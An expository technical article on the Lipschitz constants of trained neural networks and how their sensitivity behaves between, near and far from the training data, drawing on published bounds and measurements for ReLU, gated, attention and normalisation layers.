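# Lipschitz constants of trained neural networks far from the training data, and what they say about extrapolation

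## What a Lipschitz constant measures, and what "far from the training data" can mean

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Researchers use it to measure how sensitive a neural network is to its input. A small constant guarantees that a small change in input produces only a small change in output, while a large constant allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. Because training uses only these examples, matching them doesn't establish how steep the function is elsewhere. That steepness affects how far anyone should trust the network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

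### Sensitivity as a single number

Write f for the network and ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, give the standard condition, which must hold for every pair of inputs u and v in some domain:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

The Lipschitz constant over that domain is the smallest L that works. The constant is global if the domain is the whole input space and local if it is a small region. A local constant depends on the region, and shrinking the region can lower the constant but never raise it. For instance, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents separate estimates for balls of radius 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 in the space of MNIST images (small pictures of handwritten digits).

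Checking every pair of inputs is infeasible, but the Lipschitz constant can also be expressed in terms of derivatives. The Jacobian at an input is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a network with a single output, it is the input gradient. The Jacobian's norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a small step. On a convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the domain.

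The smallest valid L is the largest Jacobian norm. Along the straight line from v to u, each small step changes the output by at most this norm times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the norm times ‖u − v‖. No smaller L works, because a tiny step from the input where the Jacobian norm is largest, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, changes the output at very nearly that rate.

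The domain's convexity matters here. Suppose the domain consists of two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, and f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The derivative is zero everywhere in the domain, but the outputs differ by 1 across a gap of 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is 10. Training data often come in clusters, and a network can be flat on every cluster and steep between them.

### A network made of flat pieces

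Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z): a unit passes on its input z when z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the result: the input space splits into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the function is affine, that is, a flat sheet with a fixed slope. A small example with one input and three units shows how this comes about:

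f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, x − 2)

Below x = 0 all three units are off and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and the slope is 1. The second unit switches on at 1 and adds −2 to the slope, making it −1. The third switches on at 2 and adds 3, making the slope 2 from there on. The local Lipschitz constant of each piece is the absolute value of its slope, so the four constants are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The global constant is the largest of these, 2.

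An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. Three units have eight possible patterns, but only four occur here: none on, only the first on, the first two on, and all three on. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network is one affine function, and the activation pattern determines the region. The same reasoning applies to deep networks. In *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021) write the gradient as a product of the layers' weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between consecutive layers to record which units are on. When the pattern is fixed, every factor in the product is fixed, so the gradient is the same throughout the region and its norm is the local Lipschitz constant there.

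Stargalla and colleagues count six common definitions of "linear region" that do not agree. One of their small networks has seven regions if each activation pattern counts separately and three if all inputs with the same affine function count together. The choice of definition does not affect slopes, since merging pieces that share a function changes no gradient. It does affect what counts as an *empty region*, a linear region with no training example in it, because a region defined by its activation pattern may be empty but have the same function as a neighbour that contains training examples.

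The derivative does not exist at the kinks, where one piece meets the next. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis's *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* instead used the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all their weighted averages. The norm of a weighted average never exceeds the largest norm among the Jacobians being averaged, so the kinks don't raise the maximum. Software can still return the wrong derivative at a kink. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and PyTorch then returns a derivative of 2 at zero instead of 1. They also prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

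### Two estimates with the truth between them

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general, though *ExLipBaB* (2026) does it for small networks, so most work relies on two cheaper numbers.

One is the sampled lower bound, which is the largest Jacobian norm found at a finite set of inputs, usually the training examples. The true constant is at least this large, because the largest value in a sample cannot exceed the largest value overall. In the three-unit network, training examples at 0.5 and 1.5 give a sampled lower bound of 1, half the true value, because neither example lies in the steep piece beyond 2.

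The other is the product bound. When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, so it contributes a factor of 1. A layer of weights contributes its largest singular value, which is the most its matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying these factors over the layers gives an upper bound that holds for all inputs, near the data or not. In the example, the first layer has weights (1, 1, 1) and the second (1, −2, 3), with norms √3 and √14, so the bound is about 6.5, while the true constant is 2. The bound is too large because it assumes that each layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most. Here the first layer's outputs all change by the same amount, and the second layer's −2 cancels part of that change.

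Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared both numbers on a problem small enough to check. They trained a ReLU classifier to separate three overlapping clouds of points in a square ten units wide. The largest Jacobian norm at a training example was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. They then evaluated a million points across the square and found a maximum of 144.2, close to the lower figure. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which run close to the training examples. In deep networks the product bound can be far looser than this. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to prefer the sampled figure as a description of the function near its data. But all million points lay inside the square, so the agreement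 is not evidence about inputs a hundred units away.

### Four senses of "far"

The simplest measure of how far a new input is from the training data is its distance to the nearest training example. That distance is only meaningful relative to a scale, such as the typical distance between training examples. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, two training images are on average 4,838 units apart in pixel space, and the closest pair is 701 units apart. Pixel distance also doesn't track meaning very well. Repainting the background behind a cat moves the picture a long way in pixel space, even though it still shows a cat.

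Another test is whether the input lies in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex set that contains every example. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, called prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and argued that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions: as d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at d = 100. In their simulations, the number of examples needed for interpolation grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve.

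Real images also fall outside the hull. Yousefzadeh found this for every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, relative to the hull of its training set, though the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was only about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. Image classifiers do well on these test sets, so being outside the hull can hardly be a sign of trouble in itself. The same difficulty arises in atom-by-atom modeling of materials, where *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that the hull test labels most points in high dimensions as out-of-distribution.

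For most purposes, a more useful notion is the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. From here on, extrapolation means prediction outside the support. This is narrower than "out-of-distribution", which covers any input drawn from a distribution other than the training one. If a hospital sees more elderly patients than the one that supplied the data, its distribution is different, but every kind of patient it sees may still appear in the training set. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes this distinction, separating prediction at points far from the data from methods that assume the test inputs stay within the training support.

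The last sense comes from the idea that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions. Photographs, for example, are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of pixels, most of which look like static. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this idea to answer Balestriero and colleagues. He used a second network to compress the last hidden layer of several classifiers, which had 128 numbers per image. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the accuracy, and in those coordinates most test images lay inside the hull of the training set. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. The two camps disagree less about the facts than about which space to draw the hull in, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that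 both are probably right.

Even in a toy case, a point can be far from the training data in one of the four senses but not in another. Suppose an arm of length 1 turns flat on a table, and a sensor reports the three coordinates of its tip, so the height is always zero. The arm can turn all the way round, but the data source covers only the half of the circle from 0 to 180 degrees. The training set has one reading from this source for each whole degree in that range.

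| New input | Distance to nearest example | Convex hull | Support | Surface (the full circle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip at 10.5 degrees | 0.009 | outside | inside | on it |
| Tip at 270 degrees | 1.41 | outside | outside | on it |
| Midpoint of the arm at 90 degrees | 0.5 | inside | outside | off it |
| A point 0.01 above the tip at 10 degrees | 0.01 | outside | outside | off it |

The reading at 10.5 degrees is an ordinary input, midway between two training examples, but it still counts as extrapolation under the hull test. The same test classifies the midpoint of the arm as interpolation, although the tip can never be there.

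### Four questions in place of one

Whether a network becomes more sensitive far from its training data is therefore several questions, and evidence on one often doesn't resolve the others.

People easily confuse growth of the output with sensitivity that grows without limit as the distance increases. In the three-unit network, the slope is 2 at both x = 3 and x = 102, while the output rises from 2 to 200. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the general situation, in which the outermost regions extend without end and the network keeps applying the last piece it had at the edge of the data.

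Only measurement can show whether a network is more sensitive off the training data than on it, because the definitions allow either. A function with a finite slope everywhere can still be ten times steeper between the training examples, or just beyond them, than at the examples themselves.

A network can be highly sensitive in directions in which the training data never vary, even at the training examples themselves. Suppose the output of a network for the turning arm does not depend on height, and we add fifty times the height to that output. The training predictions don't change, because the height was always zero, but the gradient at every training example now has a norm of at least 50.

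Loukas and colleagues study whether a network's behavior in the training region can be used to bound its sensitivity in regions without training data. They use the course of training as well as its result. Simple curves show why this is difficult. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it between −π and π. The ninth-degree version stays within 0.008 of the sine over that interval, but at x = 10 the sine is −0.54 and the polynomial is about 1,448.

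## Sensitivity at unlimited distance depends on the architecture

Whether sensitivity can grow without limit is the easiest of these questions to settle, because the network's formula is enough to answer it. In a ReLU network, the slope can change many times as an input moves away from the data, but it must eventually stop changing. But gated units and attention, two standard parts of current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant if their inputs can be arbitrarily large.

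### Why the slope of a ReLU network settles

A ReLU network with N units has at most 2^N activation patterns. Given the pattern in the earlier layers, a flat boundary separates the inputs that turn a unit on from those that turn it off. Inputs that share a pattern lie on the same side of every such boundary, so they form a convex region.

A ray starts at some input and runs in one direction forever. It crosses each region at most once, because a straight line can't leave a convex set and come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves, and the network's slope along the ray is constant from there on.

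The same count shows that the Lipschitz constant over all inputs is finite, since it is the largest of finitely many Jacobian norms.

The argument doesn't establish how far out the slope stops changing, though, or limit how steep the final slope can be. A unit max(0, x − 1000) switches on at x = 1,000, so a network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 could be flat up to that point and then become steep. The final slope can also differ by direction, since different rays usually end in different regions.

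For a bias-free network, one without additive constants, the result is exact at every distance. Multiply the input by a positive number t. Every weight matrix passes the factor on, and so does every ReLU, because max(0, tz) = t·max(0, z). Therefore

f(tx) = t f(x) for every t > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives t J(tx) = t J(x), where J is the Jacobian, so J(tx) = J(x). The Jacobian is therefore the same at every point of a ray from the origin, and such a network is as sensitive at distance 1,000 along the ray as at distance 1.

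Biases change this less and less with distance. With one hidden layer, weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂,

f(tx) = W₂ max(0, W₁tx + b₁) + b₂ = t [W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁/t) + b₂/t]

As t grows, the terms b₁/t and b₂/t approach zero and the bracket approaches the bias-free network. The same holds for deeper networks. In the three-unit example of the previous section, dropping the biases leaves (1 − 2 + 3)·max(0, x), which has slope 2 for positive x, the same slope as the full network beyond x = 2. In almost every direction, the weights alone determine the final slope, and the biases affect how far out it begins.

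### How soon the straight part begins

"Eventually" could still mean far beyond any input of interest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, gave a rate. They considered a ReLU network with two layers of weights, trained with squared error, and followed its prediction along a direction v from the origin. For any step h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

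Here β_v is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the two sides falls below ε once t is of order 1/ε, so halving the gap takes roughly twice the distance. The terms b/t in the calculation above vanish at the same rate.

The theorem holds in the kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at random values with a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression. The prediction at a new input x is a sum Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ, where the kernel K measures similarity and the coefficients αᵢ come from the training data. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many regions, so counting them no longer works and the result needs a separate proof.

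No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range and found an R² above 0.99 every time, where 1 means perfectly straight. This held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, which is good evidence that trained ReLU networks straighten out close to their data. It doesn't show that they become flat, because a line of slope 2,000 has the same R² as a line of slope 2. The line also may not match the target function. In their analysis, whether it does depends on the function itself and on how many directions the training data cover.

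*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the linear result to deeper ReLU networks. But the kernel it uses has no bias terms, so linearity along a ray at every distance already follows from the scaling property. The extension doesn't establish how quickly a deep network with biases becomes linear along a ray.

### Units that level off and units that keep growing

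Other units have different slopes at large distances. The table gives the slopes of some simple functions at three positive values of x, calculated from their derivatives. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The last two rows involve normalisation, which divides an input by roughly its own length.

| Function | Slope for x > 0 | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
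|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU sum: max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 5) | 1, then 3 beyond x = 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GELU: x·Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x·φ(x) | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| tanh(x) | 1 − tanh²(x) | 0.42 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Product: x·max(0, x) | 2x | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Normalised input: x/√(1 + x²) | (1 + x²)^(−3/2) | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Product after normalisation: x²/(1 + x²) | 2x/(1 + x²)² | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

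The output of a tanh unit levels off, or saturates, as its input x grows, and its slope falls roughly as 4e^(−2x). In a network, a unit tanh(w·x + b) saturates along a ray in direction v unless w·v is zero. So in almost every direction all the first-layer units saturate, the network's output approaches a constant and its Jacobian approaches zero. The slope can stay large in the exceptional directions. For example, tanh(x₁), as a function of two inputs, has slope 1 at (0, 1000), because moving along x₂ leaves the unit's input at 0.

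The output can also keep changing for some distance beyond the training data before it levels off. In an experiment from *Exactness at Inference*, a network of sigmoid units, which saturate much as tanh does, learned the function x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The target is 9 at both ends of that range, but the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

The same work also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The output of a 64-unit GELU network trained on x² grew in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. Thirty-four of the network's units had positive input weights and produced the growth on the right, while the other 30 had negative input weights and produced the growth on the left. The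 final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 the outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, against a true value of 40,000.

Of 15 such networks, with widths from 4 to 128, 14 grew on both sides. The exception ended training with only positive input weights. Two units are enough to produce this growth, since x·Φ(x) plus its mirror image (−x)·Φ(−x) grows like |x|. The slope settles to a constant on each side, as in a ReLU network.

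### Products make the slope itself grow

Multiplying two quantities that both grow with the input gives a slope that grows too. The polynomial networks of Wu and colleagues are a clean case. Each layer applies ReLU units to the original input and multiplies the result, entry by entry, into a running product. With N factors and no biases,

f(tx) = t^N f(x) and J(tx) = t^(N−1) J(x)

Wu and colleagues prove that in the kernel regime, the trained network's output beyond the training data is a polynomial in distance of degree at most N. If the degree is 3, an input ten times as far out has a Jacobian a hundred times as large.

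Products of this kind are standard in language models. The gated unit SwiGLU, which according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) appears in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, computes

W_o [SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_v x], with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and W_g, W_v and W_o are weight matrices. For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z. Both factors then grow in proportion to the input, and their product grows as its square. *PowLU* (2026) links this squaring to outliers, unusually large values, that arise while language models train, and proposes a unit that grows more slowly.

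Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, derives the Jacobian of the gated unit with the product rule:

W_o [Diag(SiLU′(W_g x) ⊙ W_v x) W_g + Diag(SiLU(W_g x)) W_v]

Diag puts a vector's entries on the diagonal of a matrix. The slope SiLU′ never exceeds about 1.1, while W_v x and SiLU(W_g x) can each grow in proportion to x, so the norm of the Jacobian is at most a constant times ‖x‖. In any direction where some gates stay open and their contributions don't cancel, the norm does grow in proportion to ‖x‖, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. The same is true of squared ReLU units.

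Stacking such layers makes the growth much faster. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that N layers of degree 2 together have degree 2^N. Five of them make a polynomial of degree 32, whose slope grows as the 31st power of distance, so doubling the distance would multiply the slope by about two billion. Xu and colleagues observed the problem on a small scale. Their two-layer networks with quadratic units could continue a quadratic function beyond the training data, but their four-layer networks could not.

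### Attention has no finite constant, but most rays never reveal it

Self-attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence, replaces each vector in the sequence with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from dot products between the vectors, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain.

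The proof is short when every vector is a single number. With all learned weights set to 1, the output at position i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = e^(xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ e^(xᵢxₖ)

At xᵢ = 0 all the exponents are zero, so fᵢ is the plain average of the n inputs. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1/n plus the variance of the inputs, which can be arbitrarily large. For the three inputs 0, s and −s, the derivative at the first position is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. When xᵢ is zero, s and −s have equal weight and cancel, but if s is large, a small increase in xᵢ shifts almost all the weight to s.

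The output always lies between −s and s, so a slope of order s² can persist only over a distance of order 1/s. If the zero is replaced with a small number, so that the inputs are 0.01, 1 and −1, then multiplying all three by 1, 10 and 100 gives derivatives of 1, 42 and about 10⁻³⁹. The last derivative is so small because one input then has practically all the weight.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that this is the usual pattern. When a whole sequence of n vectors is multiplied by R, the gaps between the softmax scores grow as R², so each position's attention concentrates exponentially fast on one vector. This concentration outweighs the factor R² in the derivative. For almost every starting sequence, the Jacobian norm in the limit is at most ‖V‖√n, where V is the matrix that attention applies to the vectors it averages. The exceptions are sequences in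 which two scores tie for the largest, such as 0, s and −s. They add that attention to exactly one vector is too simple a model of attention on real text, which usually spreads over several.

Over all sequences whose vectors have length at most R, their bound is

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

where A is the matrix that determines the dot products. For a fixed n this grows as R², and some sequences do reach that rate. Attention is therefore unlike the gated unit, whose slope grows in ordinary directions. Its constant is infinite because of rare inputs, and a test that samples random directions could easily miss them.

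*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that covers both kinds of sequence. It also contains the squared size of the input, but multiplies it by a number that depends on how attention is spread. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights at a position, that number is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). It is zero when one vector has all the weight and reaches its maximum of ½ when two vectors share the weight equally. For the inputs 0, s and −s, the weights at the first position stay at one third each however large s becomes, so the squared term does not vanish.

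Attention has an infinite Lipschitz constant when it compares inputs with a dot product. Kim and colleagues built a version that uses squared distances instead and computes queries and keys with the same matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed sequence length.

### Normalisation turns growth into decay

In most transformers, attention never receives an arbitrarily large vector, because its input has just passed through a normalisation layer. The simplest common one, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Layer norm subtracts the mean first. Leaving out learned scaling factors, RMSNorm on a vector with d entries is

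N(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

Scaling the input by a factor t > 0 doesn't change the layer's output, so N(tx) = N(x). Differentiating with respect to x gives J(tx) = J(x)/t, where J is the Jacobian of N, so the layer is a tenth as sensitive when the input is ten times as far from the origin in the same direction.

Practical versions add a small constant to prevent division by zero. Pethick derives the exact Jacobian for the form τx/√(τ² + r²), where r is the root mean square of x and τ is a fixed number. The slope perpendicular to the ray is τ/√(τ² + r²), which falls as 1/r for large r. The slope along the ray is τ³/(τ² + r²)^(3/2), which falls as 1/r³. The normalised input in the table is the slope along the ray when x has one entry and τ = 1.

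Normalisation makes the layer most sensitive near the origin. With no constant under the square root, the slope perpendicular to a ray from the origin is √d/‖x‖, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. With a constant ε under the square root and an overall multiplier g, the largest slope is g/√ε, reached at the origin. This is about 316 for g = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵.

Normalisation layers output vectors of bounded length. Pethick uses this to prove that gated and squared-ReLU blocks have finite Lipschitz constants once their input is normalised, and Castin and colleagues make the same point about attention. The usual transformer block also has a skip connection, so it computes x + g(N(x)). As x grows, the Jacobian of g(N(x)) goes to zero, while the Jacobian of the skip connection remains the identity. The block's Jacobian therefore tends to the identity, and its output keeps growing with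 x unless another normalisation layer follows.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study how normalisation affects trained networks in the kernel regime. For fully connected networks without layer norm and with units such as ReLU, they construct a training set for which the average prediction over random starting weights has no upper limit. With one layer norm anywhere in the network, the average prediction is bounded for every training set. This prediction has the form Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the αᵢ don't depend on x. Layer norm keeps K(x, x) below some number C for all x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then keeps every K(x, xᵢ) below C in size too, so the prediction can't exceed C times the sum of the |αᵢ|.

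Their experiments with finite networks are consistent with this. They trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on sine, linear and quadratic data with a single input variable. Without layer norm, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. With layer norm, the outputs soon levelled off, wherever the layer norm was placed.

Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on training. For any limit, some of the weight settings that fit the training data equally well produce outputs above it, even with layer norm. Each fully connected network with layer norm still has its own limit, because the layers after the normalisation act on vectors of bounded length.

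Even a finite Lipschitz constant may be too large to be useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes transformers trained without layer norm, under constraints that guarantee a bound throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large puts almost no practical limit on how sharply the output can change, though the model's true constant may be far smaller.

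### Why distance means little for a language model

All these results concern inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data. That is realistic for a network that receives raw measurements. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose camera records pixels brighter than any in its training images.

A language model's input can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. It is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each one. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum sequence length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so their size is bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives this as the reason why attention's lack of a global Lipschitz constant is no great limitation in practice. A text on a subject absent from the training data uses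 the same embeddings as any other text but combines them in a new way, which the length of the vectors doesn't measure.

The sequence can get longer, at least up to the model's maximum length. Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in BERT, an older language model, on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The constant rose roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so it about doubled when the text was sixteen times as long. On inputs built to be difficult, it rose as the square root, the fastest rate their bound allows.

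## What measurements show at, between and beyond the training examples

The slope of a ReLU network stops changing far enough from the data, but the network may still be steeper away from its training examples than at them. Researchers have tested this mainly on small image classifiers. The findings of two of the main studies can both be true of the same network, although they seem to disagree, because the two groups measured different quantities. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that networks are much less sensitive near training images than elsewhere. Khromov and Singh found that the highest sensitivity at the training examples is close to the highest anywhere they looked.

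### Around a loop through three images

Novak and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST. They moved the input around closed loops, recorded the Jacobian norm along each loop, and averaged the measurements over 128 training runs.

Some of the loops were ellipses through three training images. If the images sit at angles θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, spaced 120 degrees apart, the input at angle θ is a weighted sum of the three, with weights

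wᵢ = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(θ − θᵢ)

At θ = θ₁ the weights are 1, 0 and 0, which gives the first image. Halfway to the second image the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so the input is two overlaid digits with a faint negative of the third. For comparison, Novak and colleagues used random ellipses centred on the origin. Points on these ellipses had about the same length as the training images but were almost certainly far from any of them.

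The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each training image and rose between the images. It rose further when the three images showed different digits than when they showed the same one. It stayed level along the random ellipses.

Novak and colleagues attribute the effect of mixing digits to distance from the data, since a blend of two 7s looks more like a real digit than a blend of a 7 and a 3. Another possible reason is that a path from a 7 to a 3 has to cross a decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, while a path between two 7s may never cross one.

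### The steepest places anyone found

Khromov and Singh looked for the largest Jacobian norm instead of the typical one. The two-dimensional task described earlier had only 45 training points, 15 from each of three clouds, and the network had two hidden layers of 100 units. The largest norm in the whole square was 6% above the largest at a training example. A grid covering a square twice as wide gave the same maximum, 144.2.

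They ran similar tests with more realistic inputs, using MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs are lists of 40 numbers. For a network trained on its 4,000 training examples, they computed the norm at about a million blends of two examples, such as 10% of one and 90% of the other. The largest value was much closer to the training-set maximum than to the product bound. In a separate test on networks with 16 to 131,072 hidden units, they added Gaussian noise to the training examples, which makes the inputs out-of-distribution. The largest norm did not change significantly.

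Khromov and Singh also tried adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. For six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they changed each training image by a distance of at most 0.5, using 1,000 steps of an attack that raises the network's error. The table gives the largest Jacobian norm before and after the attack.

| Network width | At training images | At altered images | Change |
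|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | −5.9% |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | +3.8% |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | −2.3% |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | +0.5% |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | +4.5% |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | −4.0% |

The maximum rose for three networks and fell for three. This is fairly weak evidence about the steepest point near an image, because an input with a high error need not have a steep slope. A direct search would have maximized the Jacobian norm itself.

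The largest test used ResNet18 and the ImageNet photographs. Khromov and Singh picked the 1,000 training images with the highest norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms of these blends were higher than those across all of ImageNet, by a factor of less than two. The original images were already unusually sensitive, so some of that increase may come from the selection rather than the blending. Blending could even have lowered the norms relative to the original images.

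A maximum also depends on how many points it is taken over. In random subsets of 50,000 ImageNet images, the largest norm was on average 220.5, which is 21% below the largest norm in the full training set of about 1.2 million. The network and the kind of image were the same in both cases. A test with a million blends and only 4,000 training examples is therefore biased towards finding higher values among the blends, and this makes the small differences reported by Khromov and Singh more convincing.

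### Averages and maxima can point in opposite directions

Suppose a network's Jacobian norm is 1 at 990 training examples and 10 at the other ten, which lie close to a decision boundary. The norm is 5 everywhere along a path between examples. The network is then more than four times as sensitive on the path as at the training examples if we compare average norms (5 against 1.09), but half as sensitive if we compare maximum norms (5 against 10).

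Khromov and Singh found this kind of uneven distribution in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, where a long tail of images had unusually high norms. In their two-dimensional task, the training points nearest the decision boundary had the high norms. These few points determine the maximum over the training set but get little weight in the average.

A worst-case guarantee requires the Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum, but an average better describes what happens at a typical input.

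The studies also used different norms. Novak and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J. If every input coordinate receives a small random change with variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖_F². Khromov and Singh used the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches a vector in any direction. For a network with ten outputs, the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times this factor, so the choice of norm can't explain a very large difference.

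### Confidence flattens probabilities

A more serious difference is that the two groups measured sensitivity by differentiating different outputs. Khromov and Singh used the raw score that a classifier computes for each class, while Novak and colleagues used the probabilities that the softmax function computes from those scores.

With two classes, the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the two scores. The chain rule gives

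∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Suppose the gradient of z has norm 10 both at a training image and at a blend of two digits. If the network gives probability 0.99 at the image and 0.5 at the blend, the gradient of p has norm 0.099 at the image and 2.5 at the blend. The network looks about 25 times less sensitive at the image only because it is more confident there.

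For n classes, Novak and colleagues derive an approximation for the Frobenius norm of the probabilities' Jacobian:

‖J‖ ≈ √M (1 − p) √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1)

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and M is the average squared norm of a raw score's gradient. The formula is based on the assumptions that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes and that the gradients of the raw scores are about the same size for every class and across the input space. The table applies the formula with M = 1 and ten classes, the number in MNIST.

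| Probability p | Two classes: p(1 − p) | Ten classes: approximate Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.011 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |

With ten classes, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the norm about 28-fold. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 at every training image. The norm would therefore dip at those images even if the raw scores were equally steep everywhere.

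Novak and colleagues compared their formulas with measurements at CIFAR-10 test images and found a close match. Differences in confidence therefore explain much of the variation between test images, without any difference in raw slope. The comparison didn't include points on the ellipses, so it doesn't settle how much of the dip comes from confidence.

The practical reason for using probabilities was that their Jacobian predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the raw scores did. But some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, because the network was confident in its wrong answers. A low norm therefore doesn't mean the network is right.

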